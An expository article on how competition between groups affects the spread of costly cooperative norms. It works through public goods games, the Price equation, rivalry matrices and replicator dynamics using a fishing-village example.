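# Competition between groups and the spread of costly cooperative norms in evolutionary models

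## Costly norms and competition between groups

In evolutionary models, a costly norm is a shared rule of behaviour that lowers the payoff of those who follow it while others in the group gain. Examples include hunters handing over part of a kill, herders keeping animals off a common pasture and soldiers holding their position in battle. Such norms are common and differ between groups, even though people who break them do better and the norms should therefore fade. Biologists, anthropologists and economists have modelled when a costly norm can spread through a population of groups, varying, among other things, how the groups compete.

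Suppose two fishing villages sit on neighbouring bays. One, an adopting group (A), adopts a rule that nobody lands more fish than the bay can replace. The other, a non-adopting group (N), has no such rule. Along a coast with hundreds of villages, some fraction x has the rule, and adoption is the change in x over time. Competition within and between villages determines whether x rises or falls. Within A, a villager who breaks the rule by fishing at night brings home more fish than the neighbours do. Between villages, A may still have fish in ten years when N has none, or N's boats may take A's fish long before then.

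### Payoff, fitness and the free rider

A payoff is what an individual or group gains or loses from its interactions, in fish, money or anything else that matters to survival and standing. Fitness is a type's success in leaving copies of itself, which are offspring in genetics and can be imitators in cultural models. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, defines cultural fitness as the degree to which a trait held by one person affects that trait's share of the population one time step later. People who can see others' payoffs often copy those with higher payoffs, and *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that this payoff-biased learning can produce dynamics very close to natural selection.

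The replicator equation turns this into arithmetic. A type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. For groups, with payoffs $w_A$ and $w_N$ and average $\bar{w} = x w_A + (1-x) w_N$,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(w_A - \bar{w}) = x(1-x)(w_A - w_N).$$

In each discrete time step, the share of villages with the rule is multiplied by $w_A/\bar{w}$. If half the villages have the rule and earn $w_A = 20$ each, while the rest earn 10, the average $\bar{w}$ is 15 and their share rises from one half to two thirds in one step.

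Those payoffs of 20 and 10 come from a public goods game, the standard laboratory model of the problem. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each does better still by defecting. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues, 2022) reports a version run in southern Spain. Four people each receive €10 and decide how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. Each person ends with €20 if all four give everything and €10 if nobody gives. If three give everything and one gives nothing, each receives €15 from the pot, and the free rider has €25 because they also kept their original €10.

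Each euro in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so a player earns more by withholding, whatever the others do. But the group's average payoff rises with every giver. It equals 10 + 10z euros, where z is the share of cooperators in the group, here the share who give. A free rider always finishes €10 ahead of the givers in the same group.

If the experimenters multiplied the pot by five instead of doubling it, each euro would return €1.25 to its giver. Giving would then raise the giver's own earnings, although free riders in the same group would still earn more. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, calls this weak altruism, and it can spread even when groups form at random. In the game with doubling, giving lowers the giver's own earnings. This is strong altruism, which can spread only if cooperators are grouped with other cooperators more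 often than they would be by chance.

### Adding up the two contests

In the early 1970s George Price worked out a way to keep both contests in one account. Let $z_j$ be the share of cooperators in group j and $w_j$ its average payoff. For person i in that group, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a free rider, and $w_{ij}$ is the person's payoff. If selection is the only thing changing the population, then

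$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(w_j, z_j)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij}, z_{ij})\big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The left side is the change in the overall share of cooperators, multiplied by the average payoff. A covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities rise and fall together, so the between-group term is positive when groups with more cooperators earn more. The within-group term is the average (E) of the covariance between cooperation and payoff inside each group. It is negative because cooperators earn less than free riders in the same group.

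Take two groups of four playing the game above, one with three givers and one with a single giver. Their averages are 17.5 and 12.5, and the overall average is 15:

$$15 \times \Delta\bar{z} = 0.625 - 1.875 = -1.25, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta\bar{z} \approx -0.083.$$

Givers fall from 50% of the population to about 42%, although the group with more of them did better. If the same eight people are instead sorted into a group of four givers and a group of four free riders, the within-group term is zero, the between-group term is 2.5, and givers rise from 50% to 67%. In this game, cooperation grows only if the variance in giving between groups is greater than the variance within them.

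The outcome also depends on how much each group contributes to the next generation. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) discusses an experiment with bacteria that make siderophores, which are costly to the cell that makes them and equally useful to all its neighbours. A bacterium competes only with its neighbours if every colony must supply the same number of cells to the next generation, but with members of every colony if colonies contribute in proportion to their growth. In the example of three givers and one, equal contributions would reduce givers to 37% instead of 42%. Timing has a similar effect. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, shows that change inside groups dominates more when there are more rounds of selection inside groups for each round between them.

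### Two meanings of "costly"

So far the cost has fallen on the member, which is the usual meaning in the literature. Smith defines a costly trait as one with a negative within-group term. But a norm can also be costly to the group, by weakening it against its rivals. Suppose every villager in A keeps the fishing rule and earns 20, but boats from N come into A's bay and take the fish A left in the water, at a loss of 12 to each A villager. That loss is the rivalry loss, written $k_{AN}$ for an adopting group facing a non-adopting one. Each A villager is left with 8 against 10 in N, so x falls. Better policing inside A would not help, because nobody there is cheating. Whether competition speeds or slows adoption depends above all on this cost to the group, which modellers record in an interaction matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of group types.

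A recent simulation shows how the same conduct can carry one cost or both. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) simulates 500 consumers on a grid who harvest a renewable resource, fight, move, reproduce and copy heavier neighbours. Restrained harvesters never take more than the maximum sustainable yield, while unrestrained ones take all they physically can. The resource grows separately on each patch of ground in one set of runs and is a single global stock shared by everyone in the other.

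With local resources, 98% of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps. Over the first half of the run, the between-group part of the Price equation favoured restraint in 96% of the time intervals, while the within-group part favoured it in only 12%. Restraint thus put members at a disadvantage within their group but helped the group compete with others. With a single shared stock, every run collapsed, at step 123 on average, and the between-group part worked against restraint in 71% of intervals, because other groups could eat whatever a restrained group left. The collapse is a clear example of a norm that fails both within and between groups, but it is weak evidence about fishers who can watch a stock fall and talk about it, since the simulated consumers have no foresight.

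### Why neighbouring groups keep different norms

Competition can sort groups by their norms only if the groups differ. The free rider's advantage should make them all alike, but punishment is one thing that prevents this. Espín and colleagues let players spend money after the contributions to reduce one another's earnings, with each €1 spent removing €3. If three givers each spend €1 on the free rider, the free rider drops from €25 to €16, less than the €20 that contributing would have earned. A selfish player who expects this will contribute. But the punishers end with only €14 each, so a group that copies its best earner would still copy the free rider. If they each spend €2, the free rider falls to €7 and the punishers have €13 each, so the group would copy the punishers instead.

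But punishing costs money, which a player can save by giving to the pot and leaving the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which cooperators who do not punish can exploit. One theoretical solution is to punish those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish them, and so on. Henrich considers this a mathematical trick, since people cannot keep track of an endless series of failures. Reputation can provide some of the enforcement at lower cost, because people withhold help from known rule-breakers.

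Punishment and reputation can stabilise a norm whether or not it is beneficial. Espín and colleagues note that they can sustain food taboos, clothing customs and harmful practices such as female genital cutting. In the gene–culture models in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, punishment can also make any behaviour viable. Groups with the same needs can therefore settle on different rules and keep them.

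Henrich illustrates the point with two imaginary bands of early humans. A few members of one band happen to communicate by gesture, and a few members of the other by speech. In each band, the common method becomes more useful as more people use it, until everyone does. A speaker who joins the gesturers has trouble communicating, so migration does not blend the two bands. Because speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, the speaking band may do better over time. Competition then favors one of two arrangements that are each stable within a band, a process theorists call equilibrium selection.

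### How groups compete

The most obvious way for a group's norms to spread is war, in which it destroys, expels or absorbs another group. European colonisation of the Americas is an example on a continental scale. Norms can also spread because the group that holds them grows faster, which is largely why farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers over much of the world.

Norms can also spread by copying, without one group defeating another. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, whose stated norm is to prefer sons and who probably borrowed it from higher-status, Maa-speaking neighbours. Yet Mukogodo parents invest more in their daughters. People can evidently profess a norm well before they follow it, so one should be careful about counting a group as an adopter. Finally, groups compete for people. Prosperous empires have drawn migrants from poorer neighbouring societies, and many of these migrants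 adopted local customs.

Rivalry affects these routes differently. Raids on a village that has adopted the norm directly reduce its population and wealth. They affect copying only through what outsiders can see, and from a distance outsiders can't easily tell whether a village is poor because its neighbours rob it or because its rules are bad.

### From Darwin to cultural group selection

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that a tribe whose members were ready to help one another and sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. For decades afterwards, many biologists wrote loosely of behaviour that served the group or the species, and in 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards used group selection as a general explanation for animal behaviour. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that costly help can evolve when it goes to relatives, provided that relatedness times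 benefit exceeds cost, and in 1966 George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* strongly criticised "good of the species" arguments. Henrich thinks Williams was right about his target, but that a generation of researchers then learned to scorn any explanation that mentioned groups, including the careful accounting that Price published a few years later. In the 1990s, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived the idea as multilevel selection, in which selection acts both among individuals inside groups and among groups. Smith treats multilevel selection and Hamilton's approach as two views of one process, though theorists still dispute how far the mathematics of the two coincides.

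The most serious objection to genetic group selection was migration. In an example from Henrich, one group of pure altruists and one of pure egoists exchange 5% of their members each generation. Within about 40 generations, nearly all the variation is within the groups rather than between them, which leaves selection between groups almost nothing to act on. Migration erodes cultural differences less, because migrants keep their genes but can adopt the habits of their new group. From the 1980s onwards, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used this difference to build a theory of what they call cultural group selection, in which cultural traits spread because the groups that hold them outlast other groups, outgrow them or are imitated by them.

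The theory has many critics. Raihani and Bshary point to models in which a tendency to copy the majority undermines helping instead of protecting it, and to field studies that found as much variation in cooperation within one culture as earlier work had found between cultures. Smith objects that the theory's name covers several different claims. In some accounts, people copy the majority even against their own interest, and Smith doubts that this explains much human cooperation. In others, punishment makes it in people's self-interest to follow the norm, so the norm would survive even if the group had no rivals. Still others rely on competition between groups alone and don't specify what maintains the norm within a group. On that view, a costly institution needs continuing competition to survive, and would probably become simpler and less costly without it.

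## Writing rivalry between groups as an interaction matrix

Each A villager lost 12 when boats from N raided A's bay, but that figure covers only one kind of encounter. A village that keeps the fishing rule also has rivals that keep it, and villages without the rule have rivals of both kinds. The interaction matrix holds a rivalry loss k for each of the four cases, with rows for the type of the village that loses and columns for its rival's type.

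| | Rival has the rule (A) | Rival lacks the rule (N) |
|---|---|---|
| **Village has the rule (A)** | $k_{AA}$: two restrained villages quarrel over the boundary between their bays | $k_{AN}$: outside boats take the fish that A left in the water |
| **Village lacks the rule (N)** | $k_{NA}$: A's patrols seize nets and turn boats back | $k_{NN}$: two unrestrained villages race each other for the same fish |

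The entries $k_{AN}$ and $k_{NA}$ describe the same encounter from each side, and they can differ because a raid can harm the victim far more than it harms the raider. An entry is negative if a village gains from its rival, for example by selling stolen fish.

### From losses to payoffs

Suppose a villager without the rule earns 10. The rule adds 5, because the bay stays full, and costs 3 in fish left uncaught and nights spent on watch. An A villager therefore earns 12 before rivalry. If each village meets the others in proportion to their numbers, a fraction x of its rivals have the rule and a fraction 1 − x do not. The payoffs are then

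$$\pi_A = 12 - x\,k_{AA} - (1-x)\,k_{AN}$$

$$\pi_N = 10 - x\,k_{NA} - (1-x)\,k_{NN}.$$

With $k_{AA} = 0$, $k_{AN} = 1.5$, $k_{NA} = 0.5$ and $k_{NN} = 0$, villages of the same type leave each other alone, adopters lose 1.5 when non-adopters raid them, and the raiders lose 0.5 in confiscated gear. The payoffs simplify to $\pi_A = 10.5 + 1.5x$ and $\pi_N = 10 - 0.5x$.

The first village to adopt the rule has only raiders for neighbours, and they take 1.5 of the 2 it gained. It still earns 10.5, while they earn 10. When half the coast has the rule, adopters earn 11.25 and the others 9.75. The gap widens because each new adopter leaves the other adopters with one fewer raider to face and the remaining raiders with one more patrolled bay. The rule spreads from any starting share, though slowly at first.

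### When rivalry cancels the norm's advantage

Now let the raids cost adopters 3 instead of 1.5. The payoffs become $\pi_A = 9 + 3x$ and $\pi_N = 10 - 0.5x$, and the first village to adopt the rule does worse than its neighbours. The two payoffs are equal when

$$9 + 3x = 10 - 0.5x, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{1}{3.5} \approx 0.29.$$

If 20% of villages have the rule, they earn 9.6 while the others earn 9.9, and the share with the rule falls to zero. If 40% have it, they earn 10.2 while the others earn 9.8, and the share rises until every village has the rule. Theorists call such a system bistable because it can settle in either of two states. A coast at the threshold of about 29% would stay there, but if one village adopted or dropped the rule, the share would rise to 100% or fall to zero.

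Raids happen only between villages of different types, so neither end state has rivalry losses. Villagers earn 12 in one end state and 10 in the other. A coast can stay at 10 indefinitely, even though everyone on it would prefer 12, because no village gains by changing type first.

The threshold rises with the damage that raids do:

| Loss to adopters from raids ($k_{AN}$) | Payoff of the first adopter | Share needed for the rule to spread |
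|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.5 | none |
| 2 | 10 | just above 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.62 |

The threshold also depends on what the raiders lose. If adopters lose 3 to raids and raiders lose 3 to patrols, it falls to 0.17. If the raiders instead keep everything they steal, so that $k_{AN} = 3$ and $k_{NA} = -3$, adopters earn 1 less than the others at every share, and no number of early adopters is enough. As the rule spreads, adopters gain from having fewer raiders, but each remaining raider gains just as much from having more bays to rob.

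Two numbers summarise all these cases. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, call them B and C. Applied to the villages, B is the advantage of a lone adopter among non-adopters, and C is the advantage of adopters over the last village to hold out:

$$B = 2 - k_{AN} + k_{NN}, \qquad C = 2 - k_{AA} + k_{NA}.$$

If B and C are both positive, as in the example where raids cause a loss of 1.5, the rule spreads from any starting share. If both are negative, it always dies out, which can happen even when every village would be better off with it (a prisoner's dilemma between groups). If B is negative and C is positive, the rule spreads only if its starting share exceeds |B|/(|B| + |C|). When raids cause a loss of 3, B is −1 and C is 2.5, so the threshold is again 0.29.

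In the remaining case, B is positive and C is negative, and both kinds of village remain on the coast. This happens when adopters hurt one another badly, perhaps because their full bays flood the same market with fish. Setting $k_{AA} = 3$ in the original example gives B = 0.5 and C = −0.5, and half the villages end up with the rule.

Bistability makes the rule resemble a convention, such as driving on the left. Subtracting the same amount from both payoffs in a column of the matrix does not change the difference in average payoff between the two types, because villages of both types meet that rival equally often. With a loss of 3 from raids, this reduces the payoffs to 2.5 for two adopters, 1 for two non-adopters and 0 for a mixed pair. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) starts from a matrix of this form, with positive payoffs for people who share a norm, old or new, and nothing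 for people who do not. The raids turned the fishing rule into a convention, since without them any village would benefit from adopting it alone.

### Where the entries come from

The losses above are invented, but some models derive losses from the effort that each group's members put in. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) distinguishes "us versus nature" games, such as defence against predators, from "us versus them" games, such as fights over territory. In both, as in the public goods game, members bear the burden of their own effort and share the proceeds equally.

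Against nature, a group with total effort X succeeds with probability

$$P = \frac{X}{X + X_0},$$

where $X_0$ is the effort that gives an even chance. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* uses the same kind of success function. Against other groups, group j wins a share of the prize equal to its share of everyone's effort:

$$P_j = \frac{X_j}{\sum_k X_k}.$$

In a game against nature the neighbours make no difference, so all four entries of the rivalry matrix are zero and the rule keeps its full advantage of 2. A contest can make entries nonzero. Suppose two villages compete for a fishing ground worth 6 per villager, which they would split 3 and 3 if evenly matched. If the rule has taught A's villagers to act together, and they put in three times N's effort, they win 4.5 and leave N with 1.5. Compared with an even split, $k_{AN}$ is −1.5 and $k_{NA}$ is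 1.5. If the rule has instead kept A's boats in harbour and N puts in three times A's effort, the signs are reversed. Under the same formula, a norm can therefore help or hurt a group in a contest, depending on whether it raises or lowers the group's effort.

Contests between groups also change how much effort people contribute. Suppose groups have eight members whose efforts add up, a unit of effort costs 1, and success is worth 1 to each member. If $X_0$ is 2, Gavrilets's condition for the game against nature implies that nobody contributes, because when no one else is working, effort raises the chance of success at a rate of only one half per unit, so its benefit is less than its cost. In the contest with other groups, each member contributes 0.25.

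A group's success against nature depends on its absolute effort, while its success against rivals depends on its effort relative to theirs. When the other groups do little, a small effort wins a large share. But if every group works harder, each ends up with the same share as before despite the extra effort, which Gavrilets likens to an arms race. In the rivalry matrix, that wasted effort would appear as a positive $k_{AA}$, a loss that cooperative groups inflict on one another. Gavrilets models genetically inherited effort and deliberately leaves out culture and institutions, so the model alone cannot show that a norm would spread.

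### Why members follow the norm at all

The payoff of 12 assumes that A's villagers obey the rule. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) ask how people could come to obey even when it leaves them worse off. In their simulations, individuals decide whether to join a collective action and whether to punish those who do not. Each tries to maximise a mixture of material payoff and the value that the group's norm places on these acts. The weight on the norm starts near zero and can evolve. A person with a high weight has internalised the norm, meaning they follow it for its own sake and not only to avoid punishment.

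Internalisation of norms evolved under a wide range of conditions. According to a summary by NIMBioS, the Tennessee institute where Gavrilets worked, it evolved readily both when groups struggled against nature and when they competed with each other. Most individuals internalised norms to an intermediate degree. Some populations also contained a small minority who would make extreme sacrifices for the group whatever the consequences for themselves, and another minority whom norms did not affect at all.

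Norms that encouraged people to punish free riders worked much better than norms that encouraged only participation. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* broadly confirmed this by simulating 121 combinations of the values placed on cooperation and punishment, where Gavrilets and Richerson had used nine. Surprisingly, only about 3% of people cooperated when the norm placed the highest possible value on cooperation and half that value on punishment. The higher value on cooperation had stopped people from evolving to care about the norm.

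So a matrix with a fixed 12 describes groups whose members already obey the norm reliably. If they obey only some of the time, the benefit of 5 shrinks, and the norm can survive only a smaller loss from rivalry.

### A fitness matrix for norms

The entries can also be the payoffs of the norms. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, builds such a matrix for the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. In a common version, each gets 3 if both stop. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.5. If neither stops, they crash and each gets 0.

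Each driver sees a red or green signal. A norm specifies what to do on each colour and what to expect of the other driver. Each entry in the matrix is the average reward that a follower of one norm earns when meeting a follower of another.

Suppose the signal shows red to both drivers a fifth of the time, and otherwise shows red to one and green to the other. Here are the payoffs for drivers who obey the signal and drivers who do the opposite:

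| | Meets a driver who obeys | Meets a driver who does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeys the signal** | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| **Does the opposite** | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Both drivers stop a fifth of the time, earning 3 each, and take turns otherwise, earning 2.25 on average, which gives the 2.4. The structure is the same as on the coast with heavy raids, in that obeying is best if most others obey and doing the opposite is best if most others do the opposite. With only these two norms present, B is −0.4 and C is 0.5, so the obedient drivers take over if they start above 44% of the population.

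Puelma Touzel's full matrix also includes drivers who always go and drivers who choose at random. Puelma Touzel applies the replicator equation to it and finds that obeying the signal wins from the vast majority of starting mixtures when the signal often shows red to both drivers. When it shows red to both less often, doing the opposite of the signal also wins from a significant share of starting mixtures. The drivers are individuals who meet at random, not groups that raid each other, so the model has nothing like a village's internal discipline. Its advantage over the rivalry matrix is that every entry follows from the rules of the game.

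### What a fixed matrix leaves out

A fixed matrix gives every village of a type the same losses, whatever its size, but size can matter a good deal. In Gavrilets's contest between groups, doubling the number of members halves each member's contribution, so a large group is no stronger than a small one when efforts simply add up. It is stronger only if its members achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts.

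Helbing and Johansson represent such differences with a single number, the relative power of two populations, which can reflect size, money, weapons or status. Their two populations prefer opposite behaviours, like nudists and people in swimsuits sharing a beach. When everyone cares more about matching others than about their own preference, one population usually adopts the other's norm. Each keeps its own norm only if the two are about equally powerful and start with similar shares of people following their own preference. Resistance to the eventual winner may grow for a while before it collapses, so early trends can be misleading.

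The payoff equations ignore distance, assuming that a village is as likely to face rivals from the far end of the coast as from the next bay. Suppose instead that each village deals only with the two beside it and copies a neighbour that does better, and that raids cost 3. A lone adopter earns 9 and its neighbours 9.75, so it gives up the rule. But two adopters side by side earn 10.5 each, because each has only one hostile neighbour, while the villages next to them earn 9.75. The rule then spreads outwards from that pair, although two villages among hundreds are far below the 29% threshold. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* runs its game on several kinds of network because such patterns of contact affect the outcome.

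Alliances break the assumption that a loss depends only on the two villages involved. If adopters defend each other, raids do less damage as the rule spreads. If the loss falls linearly from 3 when adopters are very rare to 0 when every village has adopted, the threshold drops from 0.29 to 0.17.

Losses may also depend on the groups' payoffs. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024), which uses a partial differential equation to model a population of groups over time, groups compete in pairs and the one with the higher payoff is more likely to win. In one version, that group's chance of winning is one half plus half the payoff gap, with the gap measured as a fraction of the largest possible. A lead of 2 where the largest possible lead is 4 would give it a 75% chance. In other versions, the modeller can set how strongly a payoff lead affects the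 chance of winning separately from how often groups fight. A fixed matrix has the same entries for frequent skirmishes and rare but decisive wars if the average loss is the same.

The environment can also shift the balance. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models two groups with different norms for judging who deserves help, whose sizes change as they compete. When the environment is constant, the outcome depends on a threshold, as on the coast, and if both groups have the same norm, the larger one wins. A favourable environment tends to help norms that work well with outsiders, while a poor one tends to help norms that maintain cooperation inside the group. On the coast, a run of bad fishing years could change the rule's value of 5, and so the share of villages it needs.

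Finally, groups learn from each other. In *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (2021), groups can copy their neighbours' cooperative behaviour without setting up the institutions that sustain it. When copying is easy, groups with weak institutions do well, and selection turns against groups that put resources into strong ones. In the village example, N's fishers might learn restraint from A without running any patrols. The 2-point gap between 12 and 10 would then shrink or change sign, even without any raids.

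## Normalised group fitness and the speed of adoption

The share x rises while villages with the fishing rule earn more than villages without it, and falls while they earn less. Modellers relate the speed of this change to the difference in payoff in several ways. A common one uses normalised group fitness, which is a group's payoff divided by the average over all groups.

Suppose the coast has a fixed number of bays, which successors fill in each step, and every village leaves successors in proportion to its payoff. The share x is then multiplied by $\pi_A/\bar{\pi}$, the adopting villages' payoff over the average, which is their normalised fitness. Subtracting x gives $\Delta x = x(\pi_A - \bar{\pi})/\bar{\pi}$. As in the replicator equation, $\pi_A - \bar{\pi}$ equals $(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_N)$, and so

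$$\Delta x = \frac{x(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_N)}{\bar{\pi}}.$$

On the coast where adopters lose 1.5 to raids and raiders lose 0.5 to patrols, villages with the rule earn 10.65 and the others earn 9.95 when 10% of villages have the rule. The average is 10.02, so the adopters' normalised fitness is 1.063 and that of the others is 0.993. In one step x, the share of villages with the rule, rises by 0.09 × 0.7 / 10.02, or about 0.0063. On a coast of a thousand villages, the number with the rule goes from 100 to 106.

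Adoption starts slowly, taking 24 steps to go from 10% to half the coast and only 12 more to pass 90%. This is partly because x(1 − x) is small when either type is rare. It rises from 0.09 at a share of 10% to 0.25 at one half. The payoff gap also widens as the rule spreads.

Heavier raids would stop adoption. At a share of 10%, an adopting village earns $12 - 0.9\,k_{AN}$, which falls to 9.95 when $k_{AN}$ is about 2.28. Both types then have a normalised fitness of 1, and x does not change. With any larger loss, x falls. At a share of one half, there are fewer raiders, so adoption stops only when the loss from raids reaches 4.5.

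### What dividing by the average does

The calculation of 2.28 did not use the average payoff. As long as payoffs are positive, dividing by the average changes the speed of adoption but not its direction. It also does not move the tipping points of the bistable coasts, including the 29% threshold when raids cost 3.

Suppose a run of bad years takes 8 from every villager on the coast, with or without the rule. Adopters now earn 2.65 and the others 1.95. The gap is still 0.7, but the average has dropped to 2.02, so x rises by 0.031 in a step instead of 0.0063, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 9 steps instead of 36. The rule spreads faster because successors depend on relative payoff, and the gap of 0.7 is 7% of the average before the bad years and 35% during them.

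This result needs payoffs with a meaningful zero. If payoff counts surviving successors, zero means that the village leaves none. If it counts money, the speed depends on how the modeller converts money into successors. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, define fitness as $1 - w + w\pi$, where w is the weight of the game against a baseline that everyone shares. With w = 0.1, the denominator in the example grows from 10.02 to 19.02 and adoption is about half as fast. Converting a model's steps into years therefore requires evidence about the baseline.

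The formula fails when payoffs are negative. If every villager lost 11 instead of 8, the average would be −0.98, and the formula would show x falling by 0.064 even though adopters were still doing better. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) avoid this in *The Cooperation Ceiling* by using the same kind of baseline and choosing the weight on payoff so that every player's fitness stays positive.

Whether to divide by the average fitness depends on what sets the pace of replacement. In the Moran process, one individual at a time leaves a copy of itself, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a random member of the population. Suppose the individuals are 100 villages, ten of which have the rule. The next event adds an adopter with probability 0.0957 and removes one with probability 0.0894. Otherwise, the copy replaces a village of its own type. A hundred such events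 add about 0.63 adopters on average, or 0.0063 of all villages, as in the formula.

The Moran process fixes the number of replacement events in a given time. In *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018), groups instead copy themselves at a rate that rises with their average payoff, so a population with a higher average payoff sees more replacements in a year. Each event still moves the share by an amount inversely proportional to average fitness, but the number of events is proportional to average fitness, so the two effects cancel and leave the replicator equation without division by average fitness. The divided form suits a coast where storms empty three bays a year whatever the catch, while the undivided form suits one where villages send out settlers whenever they have the resources to.

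Traulsen and colleagues derived both forms from rules for single individuals. In large populations, the Moran process leads to the divided equation, and comparing payoffs in pairs can lead to the undivided one. They simulated both in a prisoner's dilemma with 200 players, starting with 10% defectors. Defection took over under both rules, but much faster under the Moran process. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) describes the division as a rescaling of time by a factor that depends on the state of the population. The division doesn't change the resting points or their local stability, even when individuals sometimes change type at random.

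The first of two exceptions arises when two populations interact and each has its own average fitness. Traulsen and colleagues use a game between males and females, in which the best behaviour for each sex depends on what the other is doing. Dividing the two rates of change by different averages alters their ratio, and therefore the path. The two shares then spiral into the equilibrium instead of circling it for ever. The same could happen where coastal fishers copy only fishers and inland farmers copy only farmers.

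The other exception is large steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied congestion games, in which a choice loses value as more people make it. A model with the division converged however large the step, while a model of copying in pairs, which has no division, could become unstable or even chaotic.

The coast has a similar case, in which adopters reduce each other's payoffs by 3 and half the villages end up with the rule. If the share of villages with the rule starts at 40%, the division by the average is left out, and villages do ten steps' worth of copying before they check payoffs again, the share goes to 64%, then 32%, then 71%, and eventually swings between about 28% and 72%. With the division, it settles at one half.

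All these equations describe large populations, where chance averages out, but chance matters when only one village has the rule. In the Moran process, on a coast of 100 villages where raids cause a loss of 1.5, a rule that starts in one village has about a 7% chance of eventually spreading to all of them, compared with 1% for a rule with no advantage. The rule therefore usually disappears by chance, even though selection favours it whatever share of villages has it.

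Selection can also act on which group disappears. In *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016), a group splits when it grows too large, and another group then dies, chosen with a probability inversely proportional to its fitness. Adding this rule to the Moran process for the villages nearly doubles the speed of adoption, to 0.012 per hundred events. In Böttcher and Nagler's own model, with ten groups of ten and no migration, cooperation has the advantage once its benefit exceeds 1.59 times its cost, compared with 2.25 times when the dying group is picked at random.

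### One village against another

Other rules compare two groups directly, because a villager deciding whether to copy the next bay, or a war party attacking it, does not need the average over the whole coast. Suppose an A village earning 10.65 meets an N village earning 9.95, and let p be the probability that A prevails, either by replacing N or because N copies it.

The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics, depends on the payoff difference:

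$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_A - \pi_N)}}.$$

The parameter β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 both outcomes are equally likely, and at very high β the richer village almost always prevails. For the two villages, p is 0.52 when β is 0.1, 0.67 when it is 1, and 0.999 when it is 10. A village can also copy a poorer one, with probability 0.33 when β is 1. This makes the rule more plausible as a model of people, since *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) cites problem-solving experiments in which a noisy imitation rule described social learning best, though the noise need not have exactly this shape.

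The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, makes the chance of victory a share of total strength:

$$p = \frac{\pi_A^{\gamma}}{\pi_A^{\gamma} + \pi_N^{\gamma}}.$$

Gavrilets's contest between groups is the case γ = 1, with effort in place of payoff. With γ = 1, the A village wins with probability 10.65/20.6, or 0.52. A larger γ increases the leading village's chance of winning, and at γ = 10 the A village wins with probability 0.66.

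The locally normalised rule starts from one half and adds half the payoff gap, measured against the two villages' combined payoffs:

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{\pi_A - \pi_N}{|\pi_A| + |\pi_N|}\right].$$

This again gives 0.52, because when payoffs are positive it reduces to the Tullock contest with γ = 1. The two differ when a payoff is negative. If one village makes a small profit and the other a small loss, the gap between their payoffs equals the sum of the absolute values, so the profitable village wins with certainty however small the gap is.

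The rule described earlier from *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* is globally normalised. It gives 0.64 here because payoffs on this coast run from 9.5 to 12, so the largest possible gap is 2.5.

The rules respond differently when everyone's circumstances change:

| Chance that A prevails | 10.65 against 9.95 | All payoffs 8 lower | All payoffs doubled |
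|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Tullock with γ = 1, or locally normalised | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Tullock with γ = 10 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Globally normalised | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Under the Fermi rule, subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not affect the speed of adoption, but changing the units does, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. Under the Tullock contest, the locally normalised rule and normalised group fitness, an equal loss affects the speed and a change of units does not. A modeller who finds that hardship speeds up adoption should therefore check whether the result comes from conditions on the coast or from the choice of rule.

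These probabilities turn into a speed once the number of contests is known. If the villages pair off at random once per step, A meets N in a fraction of cases proportional to x(1 − x), and

$$\Delta x = x(1-x)(2p - 1).$$

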